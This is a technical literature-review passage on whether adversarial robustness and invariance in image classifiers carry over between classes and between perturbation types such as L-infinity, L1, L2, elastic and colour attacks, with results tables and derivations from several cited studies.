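In the single-class runs by Losch and colleagues, the unattacked classes ended up much less robust than they do under full adversarial training. Proponents of the view that networks learn robustness class by class emphasise this shortfall. Most of the evidence for the view comes from changes that involve no attacker, such as rotation, lighting and viewpoint. A classifier is invariant to such a change if the change does not alter its output. In several experiments, networks that had learned to ignore rotation on some classes only partly ignored it on others, even though rotation works the same way on a picture of any class.

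### Invariance in large and small classes

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, asked whether invariance spreads from classes with many training images to classes with few. They made three versions of Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. In one they rotated each image by a random angle, in another they replaced the black background with a random shade of grey, and in the third they thickened or thinned the strokes. They applied one random change to each image before training and kept it fixed, so a class with few images also had few variations.

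They then removed pictures until the class sizes were very unequal. Of the 7,864 remaining training pictures, 4,828 belonged to the largest class and 5 to the smallest. They repeated this with 30 random orderings of the classes, so the results don't depend on which characters were rare.

To measure invariance, Zhou and colleagues compared the probabilities that the network gives to a picture $x$ and to a transformed copy $x'$. For a class $j$, the measure is

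$$\mathrm{eKLD}_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \in j,\; x' \sim T(\cdot|x)} \Big[ \sum_i P(i|x) \log \frac{P(i|x)}{P(i|x')} \Big]$$

where $T$ is the distribution of random changes and $P(i|x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$. The value is zero if the change has no effect. If a network is 90% sure of one character and gives the other 10% to a second, and a rotation makes it split its estimate evenly between them, that picture contributes about 0.37.

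In all three versions, the measure rose as the classes got smaller, so the network was least invariant on the rarest characters. Resampling, which shows the network every class equally often in the later part of training, reduced the problem but left a clear difference between large and small classes. Zhou and colleagues suggest the difference remains because repeating the same five rotated pictures adds no new angles.

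Small classes also have fewer original pictures, which could explain the result even if the network shares invariance across classes. To check this, the researchers gave every class five original pictures and made some classes larger only by adding transformed copies of those five. The trend was the same, so it depends largely on how many variations of a class the network has seen. If the network had learned from the large classes to handle rotation in general, it should have needed much less variety in the small ones. The curves therefore show that invariance does not transfer fully between classes, but they can't rule out some transfer, because the researchers did not compare these networks with one trained on the small classes alone.

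Their remedy, generative invariance transfer (GIT), explicitly transfers variation between classes. They trained an image-generating network on the whole dataset, without class labels, to turn a picture into plausible variants of itself. While training the classifier, they used this generator to alter up to half of each batch, and on most datasets they altered only pictures from small classes. The table shows accuracy in percent, with every class counting equally. LDAM is a training loss designed for unequal class sizes.

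| Dataset, with unequal class sizes | Resampling | Resampling + GIT | LDAM + resampling | LDAM + resampling + GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, background shade | 42.2 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 58.9 |
| Characters, stroke width | 39.5 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| German traffic signs | 64.5 | 75.2 | 77.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0 | 42.7 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 17.0 | 17.4 | 20.5 | 22.0 |

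GIT brought large gains for characters and for traffic signs, which appear in very different light and weather, but small gains for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It brought none for iNaturalist, a collection of 8,142 species. Zhou and colleagues left rotation out of this part of the study because they knew of no generator of this kind that had learned it.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how much invariance GIT transferred. On the background dataset, GIT did better than training with unlimited samples of the true transformation (50.0% against 44.2%), so the generator must have added some other useful variation. On CIFAR-10, training with the ordinary loss and a standard set of image alterations reached 78.8%, more than GIT did. The per-class measurements of invariance are better evidence. GIT made the classifier more evenly invariant, with the biggest improvement in the smallest classes,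 although it made the largest classes slightly worse. So the large classes contained the variation that the small ones lacked. A generator trained without labels could apply that variation to every class, but an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures was much worse at carrying it across classes.

### Pairs missing from training altogether

Even the smallest class in these experiments had five transformed pictures, whereas Omran and Schiele withheld whole pairs of class and attribute. They tested a variety of models and training objectives, and tentatively reported difficulty with corruptions, rotations and abstract depictions. The published abstract gives no figures, and in the abstract of their companion paper they argue for the setting without reporting results. Their finding therefore supports the class-by-class view, but it can't show how large the shortfall is.

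Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, ran a simpler experiment with the handwritten digits of MNIST. They rotated each image to eight evenly spaced angles. Nine of the digits appeared in training at all eight angles, while the tenth never appeared upright. The test was to recognise that digit upright. They repeated this with each digit as the incomplete one, using a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

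All three networks did considerably worse on the missing pair than on new pictures of familiar pairs. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of very wide networks, which predict the label of a new picture from its similarity to the training pictures. Take two digits at $N$ angles each, label them $+1$ and $-1$, and arrange the $2N$ pictures in a ring so that the two digits alternate. If one picture is missing from training, the error of the network's prediction for it is

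$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle}$$

Each $\lambda$ measures how strongly the network's similarity function represents a pattern of a given frequency around the ring. $\lambda_N$ belongs to the highest-frequency pattern, the alternation between the two digits, and $\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle$ is the average of $1/\lambda$ over all frequencies. The network classifies the missing picture correctly if $\varepsilon$ is below 1. In a fully connected network, the error is smaller when the two digits look more different, which increases $\lambda_N$, and when neighbouring rotations look more alike, which increases $\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle$.

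On this account, a network that recognises an upright 5 does so because it has seen a 5 at nearly the same angle, not because it has learned about rotation from other digits. When Perin and Deny extend the theory to ten digits, they treat each pair of classes separately, so training on more digits at every angle brings no extra benefit. They conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry from examples unless their architecture already contains it.

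That conclusion may be too strong. The theory matches the trained networks only qualitatively. In the wide-network calculations, one type of convolutional network, which averages its features over all positions in the picture, made remarkably small errors on missing rotations, and Perin and Deny can only speculate about why. The design may also encourage failure, because every upright picture in training belongs to one of the other nine digits, so a network could learn that an upright picture is probably not a 5. A similar bias may affect Losch and colleagues' single-class runs.

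### The effect of seeing more combinations

If networks always learned invariance separately for each class, seeing other classes from more angles would not help with a missing combination. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) varied the number of combinations seen in training. They arranged their images in a grid with object categories as rows and viewpoints as columns, and held out one cell in every row and every column for testing. They trained networks on increasing shares of the remaining cells. The total number of training images stayed the same, so more cells meant fewer images in each.

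The networks had to classify both the category and the viewpoint. One dataset contained photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six categories and seen from six directions. Another contained realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models at five angles. A third placed digits in nine positions, and a fourth showed them at nine sizes.

On all four datasets, training on more combinations substantially improved accuracy on the held-out ones, although accuracy on familiar combinations fell somewhat. Accuracy on held-out combinations also rose when Madan and colleagues started with the viewpoints nearest the missing one and added ever more distant ones, which suggests that the improvement does not come only from having closer training viewpoints. This is hard to explain if networks only fill in gaps between similar poses, as Perin and Deny's theory suggests.

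Madan and colleagues looked for the cause in the individual units of the last convolutional layer. They averaged each unit's activity for every cell of the grid and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. For a unit that responds mainly to category, they computed

$$S = \frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the unit's average activity for its preferred category and $\bar{a}$ is its average for the others, so $S$ measures how selective the unit is. Its highest and lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints are $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$, so $I$ measures how invariant it is to viewpoint. A unit that is fully active for a Ford Thunderbird from every angle and inactive for other cars has a specialisation score $\Gamma$ of 1. A unit that is active only for a Thunderbird seen from the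 front has a score of 0.

The typical score and accuracy on held-out combinations both rose with the number of combinations in training. Both were also higher when separate networks learned category and viewpoint than when one network learned both. Extra size does not explain the advantage, because a pair of small separate networks outperformed a shared network with eight times as many units. Madan and colleagues infer that specialised units make the generalisation possible, though their evidence is correlational.

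These results suggest that networks trained on narrow data learn in ways tied to particular classes, and that more varied data can make their learning less class-specific. However, the test was easier than the one in class-subset adversarial training. Each category appeared in training from several viewpoints and was missing only some, whereas the unattacked classes in Losch and colleagues' experiments appeared only in clean form.

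Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, came closer to that harder test. They trained networks to tell 50 individual objects apart, such as 50 models of aeroplane. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in every orientation, and the rest only in a restricted range. With the total number of images fixed, showing more objects in every orientation improved recognition of the others in orientations left out of their training images. This happened even when the objects shown in every orientation were aeroplanes and the others were abstract figures made of blocks.

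The improvement came mainly from orientations that look like a familiar view rotated within the picture plane. Networks still did poorly on many views that showed a different side of the object. This limit is reasonable, because a network cannot work out what an unseen side looks like from a general skill alone. Rotating a picture in its own plane reveals no new side, so the network only had to apply what it had learned from other objects.

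Cooper and colleagues therefore found that learning carried over for the same kind of rotation on which Perin and Deny's networks failed. Cooper and colleagues showed up to 40 objects over a continuous range of orientations, while Perin and Deny's main test used nine complete digits at eight angles. This difference in variety might explain the conflict, but the experiments also used different images and tasks. Still, Cooper and colleagues' result is strong evidence against the extreme version of the class-by-class view, in which nothing learned on one class helps another.

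### Uneven robustness when every class is attacked

Adversarial training protects some classes much more than others, even when it trains on attacks against all of them. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured the gap in robust accuracy between the most and least robust classes on six datasets. The gap was 6 points on MNIST, but it reached 40 to 50 points on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 80 points on ImageNet. The table shows the robust accuracy of each CIFAR-10 class, in percent.

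| Class | Standard adversarial training, PGD | TRADES, PGD | Standard adversarial training, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 63.8 | 67.8 | 84.5 |
| Car | 71.6 | 80.6 | 87.7 |
| Bird | 39.1 | 37.8 | 71.0 |
| Cat | 25.3 | 29.4 | 68.3 |
| Deer | 36.7 | 40.6 | 78.9 |
| Dog | 38.6 | 43.9 | 69.2 |
| Frog | 57.4 | 59.3 | 86.3 |
| Horse | 59.5 | 66.9 | 82.9 |
| Ship | 63.1 | 71.8 | 87.6 |
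| Truck | 66.8 | 65.6 | 86.4 |
| All ten | 52.1 | 56.3 | 80.2 |

Cats are the weakest class and cars the strongest in every column, although the gap shrinks from 46 to 19 points when the attacker has to prepare the attack on another network. This consistency suggests that the images themselves cause much of the unevenness. Tian and colleagues found that attacks mostly make the network mistake a class for one that resembles it. The network confuses cats and dogs with each other, and among house numbers it mistakes a 6 for an 8. In STL-10, another collection of photographs, attacks almost never made it mistake a dog for a truck.

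A single general skill would also produce these gaps, so they do not show that the network learned robustness separately for each class and learned it badly for cats. Suppose a network limits the effect of any perturbation, so that an attacker can reduce the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by at most two points. If that lead is typically three points for cars and one point for cats, an attacker can cause a typical cat to be misclassified but not a typical car, even though the network limits perturbations equally well for both.

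Similar error rates across classes also don't show that the classes share robustness. In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) compared three networks on ImageNet. The one without adversarial training had the most even error rates under attack, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points between classes, because it misclassified almost everything, with an average error of 94.1%.

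Their attempt to narrow the gap also shows that average robustness can change a lot while the differences between classes remain. They added extra entries to each training label to record which transformation had altered the image, giving 3% of the label's weight to the transformation and the rest to the class. Under attack, average error fell from 70.3% with ordinary adversarial training to 32.7%, but the standard deviation between classes fell only from 15.8 to 15.3 points, a relative reduction of 2.8%. The 5.73% reduction reported in Amerehi and Healy's abstract is for clean images.

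The large fall in average error needs to be checked with a stronger attack. The attacked error is only 6 points above the clean error of 26.7%, and the only attack used was a 40-step PGD, which may have missed perturbations that another attack would find. Tian and colleagues found that, against one defence, a modified PGD attack cut the robust accuracy of deer from 47.9% to 23.0%, but that of horses only from 70.5% to 66.9%. A weak attack can therefore make the gap between classes look much smaller than it is.

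The class-split runs give better evidence on whether robustness is tied to a class, because they compare the same class with and without attacks on it in training.

### From natural transformations to attacks

The main objection to the class-by-class view is that its best evidence concerns natural transformations, while adversarial robustness concerns the worst change an attacker can find. Zhou and colleagues averaged over random rotations and shades. A network could do well on average and still fail on the one change an attacker would choose. So even perfect transfer of rotation invariance between classes would not guarantee that adversarial robustness transfers.

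Poor transfer of rotation invariance does not rule out good transfer of adversarial robustness either, because the two tasks involve changes of very different sizes. The background version of Kuzushiji-49 replaces black with a shade of up to 100 on a scale of 0 to 255. On a picture of 28 by 28 pixels that is four-fifths background, the largest such change has an L2 length of almost 10 if pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Losch and colleagues limited attacks to an L2 length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have about four times as many values. An attacked picture of a truck therefore stays very close to a clean one, and the network has trained on thousands of clean truck pictures. To resist the attack, it mainly has to keep its output from changing quickly near pictures it can already classify. It might learn that from any class, whereas recognising a character at a new angle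 may require features that it has not yet connected with that character.

On the other hand, an attacker tailors each perturbation to the image and its class, which could make transfer harder. Training on attacked cats trains the network on the boundary between cats and dogs, which may not help it much in telling a truck from a car. The natural experiments don't include perturbations tailored in this way, so they can't be used to determine which of these effects is larger or to estimate how much adversarial robustness will carry over.

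In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, all classes passed through the same layers and underwent the same change, yet the network remained less invariant on the small classes. Sharing of a skill between classes therefore cannot be assumed from those two conditions alone. Robustness on the attacked classes is not enough to establish robustness on the others, so a developer would have to test each unattacked class.

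The work on viewpoints also suggests an experiment with attacks. If learning a skill on a wider variety of classes helps it carry over to others, then attacking 1,000 images from each of five CIFAR-10 classes during training should protect the other five better than attacking 5,000 images from one class. Losch and colleagues' runs with several attacked classes can't settle this, because attacking more classes also meant attacking more images.

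## The view that robustness is bound to the perturbation type

Proponents of this view hold that adversarial training usually makes a network robust only to the type of perturbation it was trained on, even if it is equally robust across classes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network on MNIST digits under L-infinity attacks. It classified 91.1% of test digits correctly under such attacks, but only 12.1% under L1 attacks, where the budget limits the sum of all the changes. A network without adversarial training scored 12.4% on the same L1 attacks, so the training gave no protection against them.

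### Five types of attack at many budgets

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, made a broader comparison, using 100 ImageNet classes and 32 attacks. The attacks covered five perturbation types, at six or seven budgets each: L-infinity, L2 and L1 noise, JPEG, and elastic deformation. The JPEG attack changes the frequency coefficients that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels, and its budget limits the largest change to any coefficient. Elastic deformation shifts each point of the picture a small distance, smoothed so that neighbouring points move together. Kang and colleagues trained networks on each attack and tested every network against all 32.

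The choice of budgets can decide the outcome of the comparison. Robustness appears to carry over if the test uses only weak attacks of the new type, and appears not to if the test uses only strong ones. Kang and colleagues therefore started each attack at a budget that barely affected a network trained on that attack, then doubled the budget until the attack greatly reduced such a network's accuracy or confused human viewers.

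The elastic attack gave the clearest evidence for the type-bound view. Networks trained on it resisted it better than they resisted any other type. Training at the three largest elastic budgets improved robustness to large deformations but reduced robustness to all four other types. The budgets of different types have no common scale, but that doesn't affect this last result, which concerns only whether accuracy rose or fell.

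Training on L2 attacks, however, protected networks against L-infinity attacks almost as well as training on L-infinity attacks did, and it gave higher accuracy against the four other types. The strict form of the view can't explain why robustness carried over so well from L2 to L-infinity noise.

All these attacks had to make the network give one particular wrong label, chosen at random. This is harder for the attacker than causing any error at all, so the networks would probably look less robust in the tests that Losch and colleagues used.

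### A distribution in which no classifier resists both types

If robustness merely fails to carry over, a trainer can solve the problem by training on both types. This does not work if the two types conflict, so that resisting one makes a classifier vulnerable to the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such conflicts exist for a simple artificial distribution. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

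$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases}, \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $p_0$ is at least 0.5 and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The feature $x_0$ is large and agrees with the label with probability $p_0$. Each of the other features is normally distributed with a mean shifted only slightly towards the label, but together these weak features are informative. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 3$, each weak feature has a mean of 0.03 when the label is $+1$. Their sum then has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

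An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta$, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature against the label. This moves the mean of the sum from 300 to $-300$, so a classifier that relies on the sum is almost always wrong. With the same budget, the attacker can reduce $x_0$ only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses the sign of $x_0$ is unaffected.

An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change $x_0$ from $+1$ to $-1$, which defeats the classifier that uses $x_0$. The same budget has almost no effect on the classifier that uses the sum, because it changes a total of about 300 by at most 2. Each classifier therefore resists one attack by relying on features that the other attack can reverse.

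No combination of the features resists both attacks. After the L-infinity attack, an example with label $+1$ has a strong feature $x_0$ that points to $+1$ and weak features that point to $-1$. An example with label $-1$ has the same distribution after the L1 attack, which reverses $x_0$ and leaves the weak features alone. A classifier can't tell these two cases apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

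Let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ when the strong feature points to $+1$ and the weak ones to $-1$, and let $p_{-+}$ be the probability that it answers $+1$ in the reverse case. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$\mathrm{acc}_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-})$$

These add up to 1. A classifier with 90% accuracy under the first attack can have at most 10% under the second, and the average can't exceed 50%, which is what guessing achieves. Real attackers may find better perturbations than these two, so the true accuracies may be lower but not higher.

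A second theorem covers L-infinity noise and small rotations or shifts. If the features form a grid, an attacker who moves the image slightly can hide $x_0$ among the weak features. A classifier can ignore every position $x_0$ could move to, but then it depends on the weak features, which L-infinity noise can reverse. Tramèr and Boneh show that the average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of possible positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

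L2 noise does not produce this conflict. Reversing all the weak features takes an L2 length of $2\alpha$, however many there are, and reversing $x_0$ takes a length of 2, so neither kind of feature becomes much more fragile than the other as $d$ grows. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that L2 training gives the broadest protection, although we can't infer the reason for a result on photographs from a toy distribution.

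The same distribution also separates carry-over between types from carry-over between classes. Tramèr and Boneh do not consider training that attacks only one class, but the result follows from their set-up. Suppose the trainer applies the L-infinity attack only to examples with label $+1$. The weak features of the attacked examples then have the same distribution as those of clean examples with label $-1$, so only $x_0$ distinguishes the classes, and the best classifier uses its sign. That classifier also resists L-infinity attacks on the other class, which training never included, but it fails against L1 attacks on both classes. Robustness can therefore carry over fully between classes even when it does not carry over between types at all. This case is easier than the ten classes of CIFAR-10, however, because two classes share a single boundary.

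### Training on two types at once

Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data. To measure how severe the conflict is in practice, they trained networks on several perturbation types together. They trained either on attacks of every type for each image or only on the attack with the highest loss for that image. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. In the last column, the attacker may choose the better of the two types for each image.

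| Training attacks | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Either type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, all attacks | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, highest loss | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The theorem shows that a conflict is possible, but the conflict between these two perturbation types on CIFAR-10 is much milder than in the theorem. Without any conflict, one network could reach at most 66.2% accuracy against an attacker who can use either type. Joint training reaches 61.1%, so resisting both types lowers accuracy by about 5 points.

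Carry-over also depends on direction. L1 training gives three quarters of the protection against L-infinity attacks that L-infinity training gives, but L-infinity training gives only a quarter of the protection against L1 attacks that L1 training gives. Rotations and shifts fit the type-bound view better. A CIFAR-10 network trained on them had no robustness to L-infinity noise, and the L-infinity network kept only 8.7% accuracy against an attacker who could use either L-infinity noise or rotations and shifts. Training on both raised this to 65.7%.

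The MNIST results were worse. Separate networks reached 91.1% on L-infinity, 78.5% on L1 and 71.8% on L2 attacks, but the best joint network reached only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among the three. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the problem to the first layer of the L-infinity network, which had learned filters that ignore a pixel until its value exceeds 0.3, the training budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an L-infinity attacker could not push them over this threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can concentrate the budget on a few pixels and push those well past the threshold.

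This is the most concrete example of robustness bound to a perturbation type. The network had learned the limit of one attack instead of a general way to classify altered digits. The trick depends on digits that are nearly all black and white, so it would work less well on photographs.

The threshold also made the network look more robust than it was. Small changes to a pixel below the threshold have no effect on the filter, so the gradient doesn't show an attack how to change that pixel. One gradient-based L1 attack left the network with 66.9% accuracy, but an attack that doesn't use gradients cut this to 15.0%. Because of this problem, which researchers call gradient masking, apparent carry-over to a new type may reflect a weak test. The joint networks on MNIST had the same problem.

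### Attacks kept out of training

Kang's group then proposed a benchmark for this problem, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). It tests a network on attacks that its developers agree not to use in training. The held-out attacks were L1 noise, elastic deformation, JPEG and three that imitate visible disturbances. The fog attack adjusts the settings of an algorithm that draws fog, the snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and the Gabor attack covers the image with a textured noise pattern. Random fog or snow of this kind barely affected classifiers, but the optimised versions caused confident errors.

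The benchmark compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the accuracy that training on that attack can achieve, which is scored as 100. The table shows clean accuracy in percent, scores on the two attacks allowed in training, and the mean score on the six held-out attacks. The budgets refer to pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Mean held-out score |
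|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, budget 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 16 and L2 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Past a certain point, more training on one perturbation type makes robustness narrower. Raising the L-infinity budget from 4 to 16 improves the L-infinity score by 17 points but lowers the L2 score by almost 14 and the held-out score by almost 5. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would pick the budget-16 network as the most robust of the L-infinity networks, although it is worse against the unfamiliar attacks.

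No method in the study clearly beat ordinary L2 adversarial training. Training on L-infinity and L2 attacks together took twice the computation and raised the mean held-out score from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining L-infinity with L1 attacks gave worse results than training on L1 attacks alone.

Some defences improved the scores without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised a standard network's mean held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Training on about a billion images helped less, raising a larger network's score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both methods preserve clean accuracy better than adversarial training does, but neither brings the score near that of the L2 network.

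The L2 result is also evidence against a strict version of the type-bound view. A score of 50.7 means that L2 training gives, on average, about half the accuracy that training on each attack itself would give. L2 training helps even against snow, Gabor noise and elastic deformation, which look nothing like L2 noise. Fog was the only attack it did not help substantially against.

### Penalties meant to broaden robustness

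Ordinary adversarial training optimizes a network only for its performance on the attacks used in training. Several researchers have therefore tried changing the training objective, hoping that robustness will extend to perturbation types not used in training.

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* treats each attack as a separate source of data. To check that attacks leave distinguishable traces, the researchers trained a network to identify which of nine conditions an altered image came from. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. They then trained classifiers on several attacks at once with a penalty for uneven performance, a method called risk extrapolation, or REx:

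$$L_{\mathrm{REx}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} L_a + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}(L_1, \dots, L_n)$$

Here $L_a$ is the average loss under attack $a$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one network has losses of 1, 2 and 3 under three attacks, and another has a loss of 2 under each. Their average losses are equal, but the second network has a lower objective because its losses don't vary. A defence that works against only one attack then does little to lower the objective, so the network may rely more on features that hold up under several.

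On CIFAR-10, the training set consisted of clean images, two L-infinity attacks and one L2 attack. The penalty raised accuracy from 24.5% to 63.5% under an attack that shifts an image's colours, and from 4.0% to 31.8% under StAdv, a spatial attack that slightly displaces pixels. A network trained on a single L-infinity attack reached 50.5% under the colour attack and 12.1% under StAdv. The penalty lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 76.8%, a small loss compared with these gains.

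The paper's headline result is weaker evidence about new perturbation types than the colour and StAdv results. Against a whole set of attacks, the best accuracy rose from 16.9% without the penalty to 23.5% with it. The only new type in this set was L1 noise, which was also the weakest attack; the network with the penalty kept 74.9% accuracy under it. The other unseen attacks used new algorithms or different settings for L-infinity and L2 noise, and training had included both types. The researchers also left out one L2 attack as too strong, since no network kept more than 5.3% accuracy against it.

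Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, started from a mathematical bound. They assume that the attacker's true set of allowed changes, $T$, contains the set used in training, $S$, and more besides. For the part of the network that computes features, $h$, they define the variation over a set $N$ of allowed versions of an image as

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2$$

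This is the greatest distance that an attacker can create between the features of two allowed versions of one image, averaged over images. If the rest of the network and the loss change at a limited rate, the extra loss under the larger set obeys

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho \, \sigma \, V(h, T)$$

where $\sigma$ limits how fast the final classifier can change and $\rho$ does the same for the loss. An attacker who can barely move the features can barely raise the loss.

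The trainer can't measure $V(h,T)$ without knowing the new attack. Dai and colleagues therefore also assume that some function $s$ of the variation over the training set of changes gives an upper limit on the variation over the larger set, so that $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$. If so, lowering the variation under the familiar attack also lowers the limit for the unfamiliar one. They proved that such a function exists between Lp types when the features are a suitably restricted linear function of the image. For deep networks, they could only look for it in measurements.

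Their training method adds the variation under the training attack to the usual loss. For each image, the attack loop searches for the two allowed versions whose outputs differ most, and training then pulls those outputs together. On CIFAR-10, with L2 attacks in training, this raised accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% against an attacker who could use either L2 noise or StAdv. Robustness to the training attack did not fall, but clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

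When training used L-infinity attacks, clean accuracy fell much more, from 82.8% to 72.9%, while accuracy against an attacker free to use any of the tested types rose from 2.5% to 12.6%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose, so it may not predict how a network will do against a particular new attack.

The same penalty improved perceptual adversarial training, which limits attacks using a learned estimate of how different two images look to people. Accuracy against an attacker who could choose among four perturbation types rose from 2.1% to 24.9%. Doubling the perceptual budget without the penalty gave 27.8%, but clean accuracy was only 71.6%, compared with 85.1%. Neither result isolates robustness to unseen types, because the perceptual attack already covers many of the changes that the four types make.

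A different reply is to let the classifier reject some inputs. Dai and colleagues cite work by Stutz and colleagues that combines this with training on L-infinity attacks, aiming to withstand stronger and different attacks. If an unfamiliar perturbation leaves the network with low confidence, the system can reject the image even though it never learned to classify it. This can prevent harmful errors, but it is an easier goal than robust accuracy. Rejecting a picture of a truck avoids a misclassification but doesn't count towards robust accuracy, because the classifier hasn't recognised the truck. Rejection would also be less useful to a system that can't stop and ask for help.

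### Adding attacks one after another

Developers can also wait until a new attack appears and then train on it. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied this approach with a simpler penalty. It measures how far an attack can move the network's outputs, before their conversion into probabilities, from their values on the clean image:

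$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x} \max_{z \in N(x)} \|h(z) - h(x)\|_2$$

Here $N(x)$ is again the set of allowed versions of image $x$, and $h$ is now the whole network. Dai and colleagues proved that a network's losses under two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of these distances for the two attacks, plus a term for sampling error. The attacks can be of any type, and neither has to contain the other.

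They trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 attacks for 100 passes through the data, then for ten passes on each new attack type as they introduced it. The table shows robust accuracy in percent when each later stage trains only on the newest attack. Bold marks the types the network had been trained on by that stage. In the last column, the attacker may choose among all four types.

| Latest training attack | Penalty | L2 | StAdv | L-infinity | Colour | Any of the four |
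|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | no | **69.7** | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| L2 | yes | **69.8** | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| StAdv | no | **45.5** | **54.5** | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| StAdv | yes | **62.2** | **61.5** | 21.4 | 70.9 | 21.1 |
| L-infinity | no | **70.5** | **11.2** | **41.6** | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| L-infinity | yes | **69.2** | **47.3** | **42.1** | 68.6 | 36.6 |
| Colour | no | **66.5** | **3.9** | **29.6** | **69.0** | 2.5 |
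| Colour | yes | **61.6** | **25.8** | **27.4** | **69.3** | 19.2 |

Without the penalty, training on StAdv lowers the network's accuracy against L2 attacks by 24 points, and the next stage, on L-infinity attacks, removes most of its robustness to StAdv. The StAdv stage also lowers accuracy against L-infinity attacks, which the network has not yet trained on, from 28.4% to 6.1%. These results strongly support the type-bound view of ordinary adversarial training.

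With the penalty, the network reaches 48.2% on StAdv and 65.5% on colour attacks after the first stage, when it has trained only on L2 noise. After the StAdv stage, before any training on colour attacks, it reaches 70.9% on them, slightly more than the 69.3% it reaches after training on them.

Forgetting still occurs, so Dai and colleagues also tried mixing old attacks into each new stage, choosing those with higher loss more often. At the end of the sequence, this network had 34.9% accuracy against an attacker who could use all four attack types, compared with 29.4% without the penalty. Training from scratch on the strongest of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4%, but took 61 hours instead of 27. Training from scratch also did better than training in stages on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

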